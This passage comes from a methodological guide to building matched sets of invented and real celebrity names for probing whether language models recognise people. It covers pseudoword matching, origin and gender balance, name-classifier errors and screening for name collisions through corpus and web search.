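5. It removes real words and can require candidates to share a set proportion of their pieces with the original, typically two-thirds. For each remaining candidate, it reports the differences in transition frequency and the similarity to real words, so that the user can choose the closest.

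The choice might work like this for Barton, with illustrative frequencies from a list of surnames. Both candidates keep four of the six pieces.

| Name | Start → first letter | First letter → a | a → r | r → next letter | That letter → o | o → n | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barton | 40 | 25 | 30 | 18 | 22 | 35 | |
| Harlon | 38 | 24 | 30 | 16 | 20 | 35 | 2 |
| Parkon | 34 | 21 | 30 | 9 | 5 | 35 | 17 |

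"Harlon" is the better match, because "Parkon" contains two transitions that are much rarer than those in Barton.

Matching an invented word to a real one on neighbouring pieces leaves longer patterns unmatched. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, checked 17,706 pairs of real words and Wuggy pseudowords from an existing test of language models. The real word scored higher in 58.1% of pairs when they scored by sequences of two sounds, and in 70.3% when they used sequences of three. A model that knew no words, only which three sounds tend to occur together, could therefore pick the real word about 70% of the time.

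*Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?* provides further evidence that matching leaves some cues in such pairs. In this 2022 study's Wuggy-based test, models of single units and of pairs of units did little better than chance, so the matching had worked at that level. Yet larger language models chose the real word more than 90% of the time, and about 80% of the time even when the word was not in their training vocabulary. They can't have memorised those words, so they were presumably responding to longer patterns or familiar parts. A recognition probe could use the same cues to separate real surnames from invented ones.

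Ku and Pierrehumbert's own procedure is a better template for a control set. They generated many candidate words, removed any that matched a real word in spelling or sound, and paired each real word with the candidate closest to it in three-sound score among those with the same number of sounds. They then built a second set of pairs in which the made-up word scored higher than the real one, such as "plation" paired with "gestalt". Eight small language models preferred the real word in 77% to 99% of the matched pairs but in only 40% to 51% of the second set. Sound patterns may not explain the whole drop, because odd-looking real words may also be rarer and therefore harder for small models to learn. A researcher can easily adapt this method to names by pairing celebrities who have unusual surnames with invented people who have ordinary ones, then checking whether the probe still ranks the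 celebrities higher.

*Around the world in 60 words* (2023) describes a vocabulary test that generates pseudowords from five-letter sequences and pairs them with words whose letter sequences are similarly rare at the same positions. The last step keeps the 500 pseudowords that least resemble any real word. This suits a vocabulary test, where a pseudoword shouldn't look like a misspelling, but it would give the invented surnames in a control set fewer neighbours than the real ones.

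The experiments with shuffled-token nonwords suggested that even a perfect match on these measures doesn't make an invented surname familiar to the model, so real surnames are still the better choice where available.

### Adapting the method to names

The most important change is to take the pattern counts from a list of surnames instead of a dictionary. Many dictionary words end in "-ing" or "-ness", which are rare in surnames, and few end in "-son" or "-ton", which are common in surnames. A surname built from dictionary patterns may therefore look like an English word but not like an English name.

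The list should also contain surnames of only one origin. Kowalczyk is a very improbable string by the standards of English surnames, but its "cz" and "-czyk" are ordinary in Polish ones. A program that learns from a mixed list of Polish and Italian surnames can produce hybrids such as "Kowalini". It is better to sort the celebrities by the apparent origin of their surnames, then score and match each group separately. Mayer and colleagues' calculator accepts any list of words, and *fake_Wuggy*, an R version of the Wuggy method, learns from whatever list the user supplies. According to its documentation, the output may include real words, which for surnames means real names.

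The researcher also has to choose whether to match invented names to real ones by spelling or by sound, because English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* (Vitevitch, 2025) gives the examples of the "f" sound, which is spelled differently in "fig", "phone", "cuff" and "cough", and the "gh" in "dough", which is silent. Surnames are even less predictable. Lee and Leigh sound the same, and Cholmondeley is pronounced "Chumley". Software that converts spelling to sound makes mistakes even with ordinary words.

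Language models learn mainly from text, but they may pick up something about sound. Vitevitch asked ChatGPT to rate how much 60 made-up syllables sounded like English words. Its ratings correlated with phonotactic probability at 0.35, compared with about 0.55 for people's ratings. The syllables had regular spellings, so the result could reflect letter patterns as much as sound.

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found less sensitivity in a different task. Five language models and 60 Italian speakers chose which of two Italian pseudowords was closer in meaning to a real word. Agreement between the models and the speakers ranged from 48.5% to 58.8%, and only one of the ten combinations of model and prompt was significantly above chance. fastText, an older model that represents a word by its overlapping letter sequences, matched the speakers' choices 66.3% of the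 time. Chen and colleagues suggest tokenization as one explanation. GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which keeps an Italian suffix intact, but it splits "silargloipe" into four pieces, which probably give the model little information about meaning.

The task concerned meaning and measured only the models' answers, so activations may still contain spelling patterns that a probe could detect. On this evidence, letters are the better basis for matching, alongside the token checks. Sounds have a narrower use in catching invented surnames that sound like a celebrity's. Ku and Pierrehumbert had to reject thousands of candidates because they sounded like real words despite their new spellings. "Klooney" would pass an exact-spelling check, but a model might well connect it to George Clooney.

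### Invented entities that sound invented

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone and colleagues, June 2026) shows why these patterns matter when interpreting a probe's score. The 50 invented entities used to obtain its perfect AUC have names, such as Norlandia, that the researchers themselves describe as clearly belonging to nothing real. An appendix lists ten invented people, including "Dr. Fenwick Hartley", although the main text describes the categories differently. Most of the 50 are places, substances, events and the like.

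For a separate steering test, the researchers sorted 115 questions by difficulty:

| Group | Questions | Example | Result without steering | Result with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, obvious from the sound | 30 | Capital of Karvistan | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Invented, less obvious | 30 | Signatory of the Treaty of Valmora | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Real and well known | 25 | Capital of France | 100% correct | 100% correct |
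| Real but obscure | 20 | Capital of Nauru | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real but invented-sounding | 10 | Capital of Vanuatu | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Without steering, Gemma 2 2B refused about three times as many questions about the obviously invented items as about the less obvious ones. This fits the idea that the model treats an odd name as a sign that something doesn't exist. But the kinds of question also differed between the two groups, and the model refused none of the ten questions about real items with invented-sounding names, though ten is too few to settle the matter.

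The groups would have been even more useful for testing the probe. If it gave Vanuatu a high score and the Treaty of Valmora a low one, sound alone could hardly explain its success. But the detection experiments used only the first set of 100 questions, so the AUC of 1.000 doesn't show how the probe would do on names that sound as if they belong to the other class.

The steering results also show that a perfect AUC is weak evidence about the model's behaviour. The researchers built one direction for detecting invented entities and another for refusing, both from the model's output weights, and the two were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.12). Another detection direction, the difference between the average activations for invented and real entities, separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it to the activations made refusals less common.

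The steering in the table used the first detection direction, rotated 15 degrees towards refusal. It raised refusals sharply but caused only one refusal among the 55 questions about real things. The rotation may have contributed little, since in a smaller trial with 20 invented entities the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%.

The numbers don't transfer directly to people. A model may know the names of all 200 or so countries, so an unfamiliar name is strong evidence that a country is invented. An unfamiliar surname is little evidence that a person is invented, because there are millions of surnames. Odd sound may therefore be a weaker cue for people, but a probe can still use it if only the invented names sound odd.

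The design of the reversed word pairs transfers well to names. A control set can include celebrities with unusual names, such as Benedict Cumberbatch, and invented people with ordinary ones. Titles also need care, because "Dr." would reveal which people are invented if only they had it.

### Names chosen to be catchy

Celebrity names are not a random sample of names, even among names of the same origin. Some performers choose their names, as when Archibald Leach became Cary Grant and Norma Jeane Mortenson became Marilyn Monroe. If stage names tend to be short, smooth or memorable, a random sample of real surnames will differ from the celebrity list in those respects.

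There is little direct evidence on celebrities' names, but in an earlier study that Vitevitch describes, people said they would be more likely to buy a product if its made-up name had a higher phonotactic probability (a correlation of about 0.5). Performers and their agents may also prefer such names. The best protection against this bias is to match each invented surname to a particular celebrity's surname, as Wuggy does with words, rather than to the average of a general list. Athletes mostly compete under their birth names, so a researcher can also check whether the probe does equally well on athletes and on performers with stage names.

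Scoring surnames separately misses patterns that span the whole name, such as the repeated initial in Marilyn Monroe. Recombination can break these patterns, because swapping the surnames of Marilyn Monroe and Cary Grant gives "Marilyn Grant" and "Cary Monroe". If 12% of the celebrities and 6% of the invented people had matching initials, that cue alone would give an AUC of only 0.53, but small cues add up. The researcher can shuffle the surnames several times and keep a version in which matching initials are about equally common in both groups.

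## Matching cultural origin and gender

Scoring surnames within one origin makes each invented surname plausible for that origin. It doesn't control how common each origin is in the real and invented lists, how many names are women's, or whether the given names suit the surnames. Celebrity lists from English-language sources tend to overrepresent White people and men, as *NAMESAKES* illustrated. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that most celebrity mentions in its web data were of people from the United States or the United Kingdom. A difference between the two lists matters only if the model's activations encode information about origin and gender.

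### Evidence that models infer gender and origin

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) tested 470 given names in four open models. The researchers put every name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged the resulting vectors for each name. A classifier trained on 70% of the names predicted whether most American bearers of each remaining name were female. It was right for 66% to 77% of them, depending on the model. The researchers deliberately included ambiguous names, so accuracy is probably higher for names like Emily and Michael.

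Their second test is more worrying for anyone building a control set, because it revealed a gender signal that a linear probe could very easily pick up. The researchers computed a single direction in each model's activation space from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", with no names among them. A name's position along that direction predicted its gender with 68% to 81% accuracy, against 47% to 56% for a random direction. Occupations also shifted names along it, with names moving towards the female end in sentences about stereotypically female jobs such as nursing. The text around the name therefore has to be the same for both lists.

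*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports a similar accuracy, 71.7%, for decoding the gender of the name signed at the end of a message to Llama 3.2 3B. That probe read an average over all the message's tokens, which dilutes the signal from the name. A probe that reads only the name's last token may find a stronger signal.

For origin, Inoshita compared GPT-4.1-mini's recall of famous namesakes, described earlier, with a simple classifier that was trained on about 60,000 names and uses only sequences of one to four letters.

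| Task | Letters only | Recalled famous people |
|---|---|---|
| 99 countries | 48.1% | 81.7% |
| 14 regions | 68.2% | 85.7% |
| 6 continents | 76.7% | 91.3% |

A name's spelling usually reveals its continent of origin, so a probe could detect origin even if the model recognises no one of that name. Including famous people raises accuracy, but less than the table suggests. When Inoshita removed the recall step and asked the model for the nationality directly, accuracy on the 99 countries fell only from 81.4% to 75.0%. The model often classified Jamaican and Australian names as American, which suggests that a control set doesn't need fine distinctions between English-speaking countries.

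In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied the activations of three models rather than their answers. They looked for directions associated with ethnic groups, then for neurons whose output points the same way. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that matched the "Asian" direction mainly promotes surnames and name parts such as Li, Huang and Wang. They derived the direction from statements about ethnic groups, so this is indirect evidence about how the model processes a name. It fits An and Rudinger's earlier finding that BERT made different errors on names associated with different races and genders.

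### Where to find name parts

For American given names, the standard source is the Social Security Administration, which counts names by sex and year of birth from applications for Social Security cards. Its *Background information for popular names* lists the gaps in the data. The national files cover only US births from 1880 onwards, and many people born before 1937 never applied for a card. The files also omit very rare names, merge Julie-Anne with Julieanne, and contain uncorrected errors, such as entries for "Baby" and "Unknown". The full files are worth downloading because the 1,000 names available through the website cover only about 72% of births in 2025, according to the agency's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*.

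The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* lists 53,615 given names and the 156,621 surnames with at least 100 bearers. Related tables break the surnames down by race and Hispanic origin. For example, 91% of people with the surname Garcia identified as Hispanic. But the Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) states that the files contain no combinations of first and last names, so they can't show which pairs occur in real life.

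American voter files can help match names by cultural origin. North Carolina's has 9.1 million records with full names and, for most voters, the race they reported. Sources for other countries are patchier. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) uses a dataset of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies, which gives the share of men and women for 96,797 given names in Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin.

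Wikidata has the widest coverage. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* uses a collection of Wikidata names that includes nearly 1.5 million names of people. Most people with a Wikidata entry are at least slightly notable, so the researcher should take only parts of names from it, never a full name. The bias towards notable people is partly an advantage, because the celebrity list has a similar one.

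| Source | Best use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security given names | Choosing a name by sex and decade | US births only, and thin before 1937 |
| 2020 Census surnames | Choosing a surname by broad group | No pairings with given names |
| State voter files | Checking which pairs occur | One state's registered voters |
| Chinese shareholder data | Finding how often a Pinyin name is female | No characters or tones |
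| Wikidata | Origins that American registers cover poorly | Mostly notable people |

### What a name classifier measures

A researcher who has several hundred celebrity names to label may prefer to use software. Most labelling tools work by counting. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies in the reference data are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%.

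Lockhart and colleagues compared such labels with the answers of 19,924 social scientists to a survey. Genderize.io, the most popular gender tool, was wrong about only 4.6% of the respondents, but its errors were distributed very unevenly. Tools for race and origin also make uneven errors. Pipal and colleagues found this for voters in North Carolina, and Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, found it in six states for BIFSG, a method that combines first name, surname and neighbourhood. An older classifier, described in *Large-scale diversity estimation through surname origin inference* (2018), sorts surnames by world region.

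| Tool | Group | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io (gender from given name) | Chinese men | 13% |
| Genderize.io | Chinese women | 43% |
| WRU (race from surname) | Black voters | 83% |
| pyethnicity (race from full name) | Black voters | 36% |
| BIFSG | Asian men | 35% |
| BIFSG | Asian women | 45% |
| 2018 classifier (region from surname) | African surnames | 39% |
| 2018 classifier | Asian surnames | 23% |

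Many of these errors are harmless in a control set, despite the high rates. WRU labelled 82% of the Black voters White because many Black and White Americans have the same surnames, so the labels describe the surnames fairly even though they are wrong about the voters. Lockhart and colleagues argue that such tools measure a cultural consensus about a name rather than a fact about its bearer. A control set needs to match that consensus, because the surface cue is in the name itself. Michael Jordan is Black, but both parts of his name are also common among White Americans, so his invented counterpart should have an equally common English name, not one chosen because it sounds distinctively Black.

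The researcher should match the proportion of a given name's bearers who are female, rather than the celebrity's own gender. A name that is 77% female needs a counterpart that is roughly 77% female, even if the celebrity is a man. The model may well know that the actor Leslie Nielsen was a man, but that is knowledge about him, so matching on it would be mild overmatching.

Using a language model to label the names is risky. Its label for "Idris Elba" may draw on what it has learned about the actor, while its label for an invented person can be based only on the name. Labels for the real and invented names would then not be comparable. Labelling first names and surnames separately reduces this risk but gives the model less information. In one of Pipal and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned a usable race label for 53.8% of full names, 28.8% of surnames and 9.9% of first names. Counts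 from a register are a better basis for labels where they exist.

### Matching the two parts

When the invented parts come from registers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Label the celebrity's given name and surname separately. For the given name, record its origin, the celebrity's decade of birth, and the share of women among people with that name born in that decade. For the surname, record only the origin.
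2. Draw a given name of the same origin and decade with a similar share of women.
3. Draw a surname of the same origin as the celebrity's surname.
4. Check that the two parts make a believable name, and that the name still meets the requirements for tokens and spelling.

George Clooney, born in 1961, has an English given name and an Irish surname, so "Keith Mulvaney" would be a reasonable counterpart. "Jayden Mulvaney" would suggest someone born decades later, and "Keith Takahashi" has a Japanese surname instead of an Irish one.

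The decade of birth matters for the given name because fashions change quickly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) notes that the most popular names for babies born in 2020 overlapped little with those of the whole population that year. Surnames change much more slowly. Eight of the 15 most common in 1790 were still in the top 15 in 2020, and the main newcomers were Hispanic names, which matching by origin already covers.

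Recombining the celebrities' own names makes most of these steps unnecessary, because both lists then have the same share of women and of each birth decade. A researcher can therefore swap surnames between men and women and across decades, as long as the surnames have the same origin. This matters for short lists. Sorting 200 celebrities by five origins, two genders and eight decades would create 80 groups averaging 2.5 people, and many people would have nobody to swap with. Sorting by origin alone gives groups averaging 40 people.

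### Why independent shuffling creates a cue

Shuffling all the surnames together, regardless of origin, would produce many of the mismatched pairs mentioned earlier. If a share $p_i$ of the given names and of the surnames has origin $i$, the share of shuffled names whose two parts have different origins is about

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

Suppose the list is 60% English, 15% Hispanic, 10% East Asian, 10% South Asian and 5% Arabic. If first names and surnames are drawn independently, the chance that both have the same origin is the sum of the squared shares, 0.405, so almost 60% of the invented names would mix origins. If only 10% of the celebrities' names are mixed, this cue alone would give an AUC of 0.75.

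A linear probe can't use the origins of the first name and surname separately to identify which list a name belongs to, because neither origin on its own is more common in one list. The model itself has to represent the mismatch between them. It probably does, since it was trained to predict the next token, and a surname from a different origin is an unlikely continuation.

Shuffling within official American categories only partly solves the problem. The category "Asian" contains Indian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Filipino names, so it allows pairs like "Priya Nguyen". BIFSG makes the same simplification by assuming that first name and surname are independent within a racial group. Origins should be defined by language or naming tradition.

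A voter file offers a way to check pairs. Let $n_{AB}$ be the number of voters with a given name of origin $A$ and a surname of origin $B$, let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the totals for each, and let $N$ be the number of voters. The ratio

$$R_{AB} = \frac{N\, n_{AB}}{n_A\, n_B}$$

is 1 if the parts combine at random and lower if people seldom combine them. In an illustrative file of a million voters, 20,000 have Indian given names and 700,000 have English surnames. Chance would produce 14,000 people with both. If there are only 1,400, the ratio is 0.1. The tested model's own probability for the surname might seem a more convenient check, but selecting names by it would be overmatching.

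### Mixed and married names

Some names with a low ratio are still usable, because real people have names like these. Kamala Harris has an Indian given name and an English surname, and Keanu Reeves has a Hawaiian given name and an English surname. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) points out that many Chinese people use a Western name at work or in conversation, which produces names like Bruce Lee.

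Marriage produces more mixed-origin names, mostly among women. In Dasanaike's six states, 13.1% of Asian women and 5.8% of Hispanic women on the voter rolls shared the surname of a partner of another race. Software that gives the whole name one label handles these names badly. Dasanaike looked at Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. BIFSG identified 10.9% of them correctly from the new surname and 50.6% from the old one.

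Requiring both parts of every invented name to share an origin would reverse the cue. If mixed names made up 10% of the celebrity list and none of the invented list, a probe could reach an AUC of 0.55 by scoring mixed names as more likely to be famous. It is better to copy each celebrity's combination of origins. Swapping surnames only with others of the same origin does this, so the invented list has exactly as many mixed names as the real one. For example, Kamala Harris and Keanu Reeves could become "Kamala Reeves" and "Keanu Harris".

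### Name order, spelling and gendered surnames

Some names need extra care because their parts don't follow the English pattern.

In Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Hungarian, the surname comes first. English texts keep that order for some people, such as Xi Jinping, and reverse it for others, such as Akira Kurosawa. The order determines whether the name's last token, where the probe is usually applied, belongs to the given name or the surname. An invented name should therefore follow the order that English texts use for the matching celebrity. If the celebrity has two Spanish surnames, like Gabriel García Márquez, the invented name should also have two.

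Transliteration, the conversion of a name from one script to another, can produce several spellings of one name, such as Mohammed, Muhammad and Mohamed. It can also follow different conventions, so the former Taiwanese president Tsai Ing-wen would be Cai Yingwen in Pinyin. An invented name that mixes the Taiwanese convention with Pinyin will look odd even though both parts are Chinese. Hyphenation needs matching too, but the Social Security files can't be used for this because hyphens are removed from the names in them.

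Pinyin also removes information about gender, because names with different characters and tones become the same string. Pipal and colleagues tested how tools assign gender to 10,000 Chinese given names, half of them chosen to be ambiguous. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to label 91.8% of the names and Gemini 2.5 Flash 71.6%. For the most ambiguous names, every tool was barely better than guessing at the gender of individual bearers. It is more honest to group such names separately and match them with one another than to force a gender label on them.

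Surnames can also indicate gender. Icelandic patronymics, which are formed from the father's name, end in -son for men and -dóttir for women, and many Russian surnames add an -a for women. Swapping the surnames of Maria Sharapova and Daniil Medvedev would produce "Maria Medvedev" and "Daniil Sharapova", both wrong in Russian. For surnames like these, researchers have to swap only between people of the same gender or change the endings.

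Unisex names are less of a problem once the researcher matches gender proportions. Most American given names belong to one sex at least 95% of the time, but a few, such as Harley, Emerson and Quinn, are split almost evenly. Names whose gender depends on the country are harder to match. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in the United States and Germany. Swapping the surnames of the tenor Andrea Bocelli and George Clooney would produce "Andrea Clooney", which looks like a woman's name. Giving Andrea another Italian surname avoids this.

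A small imbalance in gender does less harm than a small imbalance in origin. If 60% of the celebrities and half of the invented people were men, a probe that detected gender perfectly would reach an AUC of only 0.55. If it detected gender with 75% accuracy, about what An and colleagues' classifiers achieved, it would reach 0.52.

### Known and unknown names in English and Arabic

Matching is harder when a researcher tests the same names in two languages, as a small comparison of English and Arabic prompts in Gemma 2 2B shows. The model continued sentences about famous and invented people and places, with five pairs in English and three in Arabic. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" had a probability of 72.8%. For the invented name Michael Batkin, the most probable word was "golf", at 12.1%. In Arabic, the most probable word for both men was "ball", at 42.6% for Jordan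 and 18.7% for Batkin. The Arabic names of basketball, football and handball all begin with that word, so it doesn't show that the model associated Jordan with basketball.

The names in the Arabic pair also differ in origin, because the prompt about Batkin calls him Muhammad, not Michael. Jordan's name is visibly foreign in Arabic script, while Muhammad is one of the most common Arabic given names, so the lower probability could reflect the change of name as well as the model's failure to recognise the person. The English pairs were poorly matched too. Barack Obama was paired with "Zarkon Helmfist", Albert Einstein with "Professor Quixley", and Lionel Messi with the Slavic-looking "Darko Plivnic".

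Gemma's confidence also didn't always separate known names from unknown ones. Its top continuation for Messi was "of", at 20.1%, and the same word reached 38.9% for Plivnic. The comparison has too few pairs, matched too loosely, to show whether Gemma recognises people less well in Arabic. A fairer test would use celebrities who are famous in both languages, keep each invented given name the same in both scripts, and match the names separately for Arabic tokens and spelling.

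## Finding invented names that belong to real people

Ferrando and colleagues describe Wilson Brown, the basketball player in one of their examples, as non-existent. Several real men have had that name, including an American naval commander in both world wars, a lieutenant governor of Missouri from 1853 to 1855, and two recipients of the Medal of Honor. None of them is known for playing basketball, so the player may not exist, but the name is still a clear name collision.

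A collision doesn't automatically make a name unusable. There are three separate questions to ask about any invented name:

- Does anyone have this name?
- Does the name occur in the text that the model learned from?
- Does the model know anything about a person with this name?

The label "unknown" is wrong only if the model knows something about a real person with that name. The model may know nothing about a person even if its training text mentions them. In Gemma 2 2B, the label for Wilson Brown seems to have been right, because the unknown-entity latent was active on his name and the model declined to answer a question about him. But the prompt called him a player, which may have steered the model away from the admiral of that name. A question without that word would have been a better test.

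A name can also be familiar to a model even if no real person has it. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes synthetic statements, which are absent from the tested models' training data, from statements about fictional cities, drugs and words, which refer to nothing real but probably occur in training text. A model can likewise learn a great deal about Sherlock Holmes from training text, so a fictional character's name is no better as a control than a celebrity's.

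### How many bearers to expect

A rough calculation shows how common collisions are. If $N$ people choose from the same stock of names, the expected number with a particular full name is

$$E = N \times p(\text{given name}) \times p(\text{surname}),$$

where each $p$ is the share of people with that part of the name. The chance that none of the $N$ people has the full name is about $e^{-E}$, so the chance of at least one bearer is

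$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-E}.$$

For the 330 million people of the United States and a given name that 1 person in 1,000 has, the results are:

| Share of people with the surname | Expected bearers of the full name | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 33 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.33 | 28% |
| 1 in 3.3 million (100 people) | 0.1 | 10% |

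Even with surnames as rare as 1 in a million, a list of 200 invented names would include about 56 that belong to a living American. The last row shows the cutoff for the U.S. Census Bureau's surname file. The census found 7.8 million different surnames, according to Newsday, and the file lists only about 2% of them, so a surname missing from it may still be real.

The formula assumes that given names and surnames are independent, but both cluster by origin. Suppose that everyone with a certain given name or a certain surname belongs to a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Each name is then five times as common within the group as in the whole country, but the group is only a fifth of the size, so the expected number of bearers is five times what the formula gives, for example 165 instead of 33. When the given name and surname have different origins, the formula overestimates the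 number of bearers. The ratio $R_{AB}$, which compares how often two origins combine with how often they would by chance, serves as a correction factor in both cases.

A FiveThirtyEight dataset hosted on DataHub illustrates the same correction. One table estimates how many Americans have each common full name by multiplying the frequencies of the first name and surname, and another adjusts the estimates for particular pairs. The adjusted table covers only 20 surnames, all very common, so it is more useful for testing a method than for checking a list of invented names.

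The formula also leaves out people who have died and people in other countries, both of whom appear in training text. All four Wilson Browns, for example, had died by 1957. But no model has learned much about most of the people the formula counts. If a model could recognise 1 person in 10,000 (an illustrative figure), a name with 33 bearers would have only a 0.3% chance of belonging to someone it recognised. A list of 200 such names would have about an even chance of including at least one. That risk is enough to justify screening, though nearly all collisions would be with people the model has never learned about.

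### Encyclopedias and Wikidata

The easiest screen is to look up every name in Wikipedia and Wikidata, which immediately shows that Wilson Brown is the name of real people. The search should cover alternative spellings and versions with a middle initial, because one of the Medal of Honor recipients is usually listed as Wilson W. Brown. It should also include fictional characters.

The lookup misses many people whom models recognise but who have no Wikipedia article. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested 36 language models on 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities. Their score, NameRank, is the share of models that can state a specific, correct fact about the entity. In a group of ordinary researchers, 92% had no Wikipedia article, yet the group's average score was 0.40. Even if every model had recognised everyone with an article, those without one would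 have averaged about 0.35. Whether a researcher had an article explained only about 10% of the variation in scores.

Li and Shi gave the models each person's role, employer and field, which makes recognition easier than a bare name does. Academics also leave far more text behind than most people, so a typical real person who shares an invented name is less likely than an academic to be missed by the lookup but known to the model.

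### Exact search of an open corpus

Few developers publish their training data, but researchers can search several large open collections of text. A common tool is infini-gram, an index that counts how often an exact sequence of tokens occurs. According to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a query takes about 30 milliseconds, so checking a thousand names takes about 30 seconds.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a benchmark of more than 60,000 non-existent terms and entities by recombining parts of real ones, producing items such as "Battle for Wagner" and "levamisole dermatitis". They kept an item only if infini-gram found no exact match in Dolma v1.7, an open training corpus of 3.4 billion documents and 2.6 trillion tokens (*Counting Clues*, 2025). Because the search is case-sensitive, they added up the matches for the original form, all capitals, title case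 and lower case.

Jung and Gonen removed people's names from PopQA, one of the question datasets they used to build *PhantomBench*, to avoid privacy problems, so it does not supply names for a control set. Their results are still relevant because they compared how often models declined to answer questions about non-existent items, rare real items (at most 15 matches) and common real items (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate for non-existent items correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare items and at 0.322 with the rate for common ones.

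This supports treating invented names and obscure people's names as similar cases. But some of the correlation probably arises because certain models and questions produce more refusals regardless of the item. The correlation is also based on models' answers, so a probe on their activations might still distinguish the two kinds of item.

Exact search can miss a real bearer in several ways:

- The text may give the name in another form, such as "Brown, Wilson" or "Wilson W. Brown".
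- A line break or unusual punctuation between the two words changes the token sequence.
- The name may be stored under different tokens at the start of a line and after a space. *Counting Clues* therefore searches for both forms. For an ordinary name, three casings with and without a leading space make six strings, which takes two queries because infini-gram accepts at most four alternatives at once.
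- The index may not contain everything the model read. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* notes that the OLMo 2 models finish their training on a separate mix of text that its index doesn't cover.
- The corpus may be too old. Dolma v1.7 ends in 2023, as Jung and Gonen point out.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tried to measure how well known academic papers were by searching for each title together with its first author. It describes the counts as unreliable because they were unstable and incomplete when the wording of the query changed. A name is shorter than a title and has fewer variants, but a single query that finds nothing is still weak evidence that the name never occurs.

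Exact search also produces false hits. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) ignores matches of fewer than five words because short sequences often recur by coincidence, and a person's name usually has only two. A search for "Wilson Brown" would match a law firm named after two partners, part of "James Wilson Brown" and, depending on how the tokenizer splits the surname, possibly "Wilson Browning". Reading the text around a few matches settles most cases. Infini-gram can also count how often two phrases occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, so searching for the name with "admiral" would show whether the text is about the naval commander.

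Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, searched more thoroughly for people's names. They wanted to test whether models could fill gaps in the life stories of real people whom the OLMo 2 models had hardly encountered. Their source was a collection of 20,686 documents by Black writers and thinkers, many of them unpublished. They removed the 21% of documents that seemed to overlap with the training data, then extracted up to 10,000 names from the rest. They kept names that occurred at most 50 times and in at least three documents.

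The researchers searched the whole published OLMo 2 training set with the Aho–Corasick algorithm. It combines all the names into one search structure and counts them in a single pass through the text, so adding more names hardly slows the search. The researchers treated a name as unseen if it had fewer than 100 matches, which left 322 names. They then removed near-duplicates and people who were mentioned only in passing, which left 156.

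The algorithm matches strings inside longer words, so "Ann" also matches "Annex". Sui and colleagues checked a sample of passages by hand for such errors. Their threshold of 100 allows for false matches, but it would also let through a real person with 99 genuine mentions. The threshold measures exposure, so a control set still needs a test of what the model learned from that exposure. Archives are a useful source of names, because the study shows that they contain real people with natural names who hardly appear in a model's training text.

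String counts don't distinguish one Wilson Brown from another, and they miss sentences that use only "Brown" or "he". *LMEnt* (2025) provides a training corpus that links mentions, including indirect references, to specific entities. The corpus has 3.6 billion tokens and 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities. It is far smaller than Dolma, so it is best suited to experiments on models trained on it.

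### Web search

A web search finds people who became known after an open corpus was collected and people on sites that the corpus left out. It is practical for a few hundred names. The researcher should put the full name in quotation marks and check that the search engine has not corrected the spelling, since a search for "Georg Clowney" may return pages about George Clooney.

A web hit no longer means that a real person has the name. *The Ghost Couple* shows that names chatbots often invent have spread to websites, books and academic repositories. Elara Voss, a name that OpenAI's GPT models often use, had no known presence before language models but now appears in at least 62 books on Amazon. On Zenodo, a research repository, the study found 1,655 records attributed to two non-existent journals. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. The records have genuine DOIs, the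 permanent identifiers used for publications, so she could look like a productive scientist in a search of scholarly databases.

Real people called Elena Vasquez exist, so the study checked each suspicious case for a person with that name in the stated field and at the stated institution, and found none. The same check works for a control set. A page that merely contains the name is weak evidence that a real person has it, while an employer's staff page or an old newspaper report is much stronger. Pages from before 2022 are also less likely to have been written by a chatbot.

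Elara Voss would be a poor control name even if no real person had it, because the tested model may already know it from fiction. The same applies to other names that chatbots favour.

### Asking the model

Asking the model about a name is the only screen that directly tests what the model knows. Li and Shi's method can be adapted for this. They gave the model a name and a short description, asked it to say what it knew in about 150 words, and told it to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the entity. Because the question is open, any fact the model knows can count as evidence that it recognises the name.

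Another language model then judged the answer against a reference text. It counted the entity as recognised only if the answer included a specific fact that was true, could not be guessed and did not follow from the description. For an economist at Harvard, the title of one of her books would count, but "works on economic policy" would not.

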